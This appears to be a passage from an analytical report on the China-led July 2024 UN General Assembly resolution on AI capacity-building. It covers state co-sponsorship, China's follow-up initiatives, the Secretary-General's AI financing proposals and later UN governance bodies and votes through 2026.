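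Nate Evans, the US mission's spokesperson, said the Chinese-sponsored resolution was in line with the vision the United States had set out in March, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI Access*. The wording borrowed from the March resolution partly supports him. But the March approach was both to share the benefits of AI and to manage its risks, and the July resolution carries forward only the first aim. A senior American official had presented the omitted aim as the main one, telling reporters in March that the resolution was about managing risks "so that we can seize its benefits", as Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) reported.

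Evans's version also omits that the July text came from a Chinese plan and a May draft that was very different from the American approach. Once the United States had decided to co-sponsor the Chinese text, it had reason to present the text as a continuation of American work.

Press coverage emphasized the competition more. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the July resolution the latest round in a "tug of war" and described the two governments as "jockeying to write the rules for AI governance". The competition reflected real disagreement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) found that Chinese and American policy statements differ on what role the UN should play in governing AI and which values should guide it.

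Very little of that disagreement appears in the adopted texts. Neither resolution contains binding rules, and the July one has hardly anything on governance. Unexpectedly, the American-led resolution offers better support for a UN role in governing AI. In it, the General Assembly acknowledges that the UN "uniquely contributes" to a global consensus on safe AI, while the UN's "central" role in the Chinese-led text concerns development cooperation.

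Lederer wrote that both governments wanted to be key players in shaping AI and had been cooperating on these first steps. That fits the evidence better than the view that the resolutions are rival sets of rules. The two governments competed over who would lead, then each co-sponsored the other's resolution, and a government could carry out every paragraph of both at the same time.

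## How did states react, and what has been done since?

### Who signed

Many states besides China and the United States backed both resolutions. The July draft had 28 sponsors when China submitted it, and a UN official read out 117 names on 1 July, according to the UN General Assembly's catalogue entry for the draft. Equatorial Guinea and Gabon appear on both lists, so the total is 143 states, about three-quarters of the UN's members.

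The list crosses most of the political divisions of 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel signed, and so did Iran, Syria and Cuba. Russia and Ukraine both signed while at war with each other. Of the European Union's 27 members, only Lithuania did not. The corresponding entry for the March draft, also from the UN General Assembly, has 123 names, and comparing the two lists gives these totals:

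| Co-sponsored | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both resolutions | 104 | United States, China, United Kingdom, Japan, Ukraine, Brazil, Singapore, Zambia |
| July only | 39 | Russia, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, Ghana, Rwanda |
| March only | 19 | India, Argentina, Lithuania, Philippines, Costa Rica |
| Neither | 31 | Mexico, Jamaica, North Korea |

Nineteen of the 39 states that signed only in July are African. Several others, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, were under American sanctions. They signed the softer text, though they might have preferred the May draft, which openly complained about such measures.

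India, Argentina and Lithuania are the most surprising absences from the July list. All three had joined the American-led appeal for support that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published a week before the March adoption as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). It isn't clear why they stayed off the July list, and none of them asked for a vote. Five of the other states that were only on the March list (Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay) had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of China.

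Brazil, Singapore and Zambia were prominent in both efforts, and Zambia later became China's main partner in the follow-up. Governments that wanted training, money and computers had little reason to turn down either text.

The July text's 143 sponsors show that it was widely acceptable, but they are weak evidence of commitment because sponsorship did not oblige any state to pay for anything.

### What governments said

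China was the only state to speak on the draft in the Assembly, according to the verbatim record, so the other reactions come from outside the chamber.

Fu Cong told reporters afterwards that the resolution was "great and far-reaching" and that he looked forward to "intensifying our cooperation with the United States", Lederer reported. In the same session he attacked the US Treasury's proposed rule on investment in Chinese technology, saying, "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions." He argued that the rule would not help AI develop healthily and would divide the world over technical standards and rules for governing AI.

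The argument about standards is plausible but indirect. The proposed rule governed where Americans could invest and set no technical standards, but companies that cannot invest in each other have fewer reasons to build compatible products. Fu's demand that Washington lift the measure was also slightly premature, because the rule was still a proposal. Despite Fu's appeal to the resolution's wording on business, the Treasury issued a final version that October, and it took effect in January 2025.

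Nate Evans, for the US mission, presented the text as a continuation of the American resolution. European governments had called the May draft "unbalanced" but signed the final version, which suggests that the changes satisfied them, or at least that they saw no point in refusing. Most developing countries also seem to have expressed support mainly by signing, though Zambia went further.

### China's follow-up

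In September 2024, China and Zambia held a high-level meeting at the UN on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Its title was very close to the resolution's, and it was led by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and Zambia's technology minister, Felix Mutati. Amina Mohammed, the UN's second most senior official, thanked both governments in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation* and called it "a truly pivotal moment" for AI.

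At the meeting, Wang announced China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. That December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building in New York. Such groups are informal clubs of UN missions that share an interest. They can keep a subject on diplomats' agendas and prepare joint positions, but they have no budget or authority of their own.

China has also run AI workshops for officials from developing countries, an activity of the sort paragraph 5 of the resolution encourages. Their value is hard to judge from attendance, and a better test would be what the officials did afterwards, for instance whether a ministry wrote a strategy it would not otherwise have written or put a working system into use.

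In October 2026 China released a progress report on the action plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Asked about the report at a press briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun talked about representation for developing countries and respect for the "digital sovereignty of all countries", according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). In that account, he gave no figures for people trained or money spent and did not mention the July 2024 resolution.

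Negotiators had taken the word "sovereignty" out of the resolution. Another Chinese diplomat, Jia Guide, had also used it in Geneva in July 2026, defining digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being pushed into taking sides (*China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026)). Guo also spoke of every country's "right" to the basic capabilities for independent AI development, whereas the resolution refers only to "equal opportunities". Both men's language was closer to Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative than to the text the Assembly adopted. Although the 2024 compromise limited what China could put in the resolution, Chinese officials still make the original case in their speeches.

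China has also revived the Initiative's idea of an international AI institution, which the resolution left out. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started work in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, about a fifth of the number that co-sponsored the resolution. This gives a rough idea of how far support for a Chinese text carries over to a Chinese-led body, though joining an organization is a much bigger step than signing on as a co-sponsor. In October Guo was still inviting more countries to join.

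Chinese officials have continued to present the UN as the proper place to discuss AI governance. In July 2026, Fu promised that China would use the UN's "broad platform" to consult other countries on major questions in the field, China Daily (2026) reported. In August, the Foreign Ministry and the UN held a two-day dialogue on AI and human development in Xi'an, China, which Mohammed attended (People's Daily Online, *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development*, 2026).

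### The report that paragraph 15 requested

The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report to its eightieth session, which ended in September 2026, on developing countries' difficulties. A search found no separate report answering this request, but he may have answered it in a few paragraphs of a report with a different title.

In July 2025 the Secretary-General published *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, a report for the seventy-ninth session that governments had requested in the Global Digital Compact. It covers many of the same topics as the missing document, so the two are easy to confuse, but it does not mention the July 2024 resolution.

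### The Secretary-General's financing plan

The financing report is nevertheless the most detailed UN answer so far to the question of who would pay, which the July resolution left open. The Secretary-General began by reporting that 59 percent of UN members had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, the figure was 84 percent. He also named computing power as a basic need, which the resolution had not done.

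He then sorted countries into five tiers, because a country's situation determines what kind of money it can attract.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable internet and electricity, very few experts, usually no strategy | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own budget |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Pilot projects, some computers in universities or ministries | Much the same; private lenders still very hard to reach |
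| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres, new companies, a strategy in use | Development banks and public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use in government and business | A growing share of private investment |
| 4, "AI developers" | Companies or institutes that train large models | Mostly private investors and lenders |

The Secretary-General's main proposal was a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. It would help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1 over two to four years. Each country would get what he called a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some computing power, data, trained people and adaptable models, plus a national strategy and links to researchers abroad. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money voluntarily. Donors, UN agencies and recipient representatives would sit on the steering committee, and independent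 experts would review proposals.

The sum is small by the standards of the industry and other public announcements. An African summit in early 2025 resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union announced €200 billion of investment. The Secretary-General pointed out that several such announcements had no clear source of money. He also calculated that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from them, even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries. The case for a global fund is largely that those 48 states are too poor or too small to interest private investors.

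He suggested several ways to raise the money. One was for big technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. The model was an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But that is only roughly $130 million a year, and the ticket charge is a tax where governments have adopted it. The AI contribution would be voluntary, so a company could stop giving in any bad year.

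Another option was to sell bonds, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, Gavi spends the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The Secretary-General thought the method would particularly suit large projects such as data centres. That seems right for buildings and power lines, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so donors could still be paying for them long after the recipients had discarded them.

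Creditors could also cancel a country's debts if it invested an equivalent amount in AI. The country would still have to find the money, but would spend it at home. Other proposals included grants that depend on results, joint lending with development banks, and a platform to help donors avoid funding the same project twice. Companies and universities could contribute computing time or teaching instead of cash.

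There is less evidence that training works. The Secretary-General cited a German programme for policymakers and wrote that over 87 percent of its graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The figure is hard to take at face value, because an official rarely implements a national strategy alone, and governments that send people on such a course are probably already working on one.

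The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a web page that tracks the Compact's commitments, lists the milestone for this work as completed. The milestone was to submit the report, so its completion does not mean that the fund has any money. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still describing practical support as the next phase, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

### A network of training centres

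A smaller proposal in the financing report has moved faster. Guterres invited governments to set up "centres for exchange and cooperation" and offer them to a UN-supported network. On 5 July 2026, officials in Geneva launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

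The July resolution had also encouraged states to create AI capacity-building centres, so the network does something the Assembly asked for in 2024. But the network's name comes almost word for word from the financing report, and the expert advisory body on AI had already suggested a similar network in September 2024. The resolution probably helped make the idea uncontroversial, but there is less reason to think it caused the network's creation.

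### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two new bodies for AI governance also come from the Global Digital Compact, in which governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with resolution 79/325 in 2025. The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026. They assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and have published a preliminary report. Their mandate is scientific, and they cannot make rules.

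According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, the panel presents its annual reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Geneva session took place as planned. Jia gave his speech on closing AI divides there, calling the UN the "main channel" and asking for a focus on capacity-building.

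Guterres has presented the Dialogue and the panel as the first two pillars of a strategy, and the fund for capacity development as the third (UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*). The fund is the closest of the three to the July resolution's subject. It is also the only one that needs large sums of money, which is probably why it has taken longest.

### The end of consensus

The American position changed after President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. This made the United States a much less likely partner for any further text that emphasizes the UN's role, though it did not contradict the July 2024 resolution, which gives the UN no such control.

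States were more divided by November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The newspaper Kommersant (2026), which put abstentions at 42, reported that Russia had written the draft and that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-authors. All of these except North Korea had co-sponsored the July 2024 resolution.

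The draft's text was moderate. Like both resolutions of 2024, it excluded military AI. It expressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). Kommersant quoted a line requiring respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American-led resolution of March 2024 has a nearly identical line. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of trying to block the draft, and said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations.

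The Russian draft's 79 votes in favour are far fewer than the July resolution's 143 co-sponsors. Russia's authorship must have lost the draft some support, given the war in Ukraine. The draft was also about governance, a harder subject that China's 2024 text had hardly touched on. The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December 2026.
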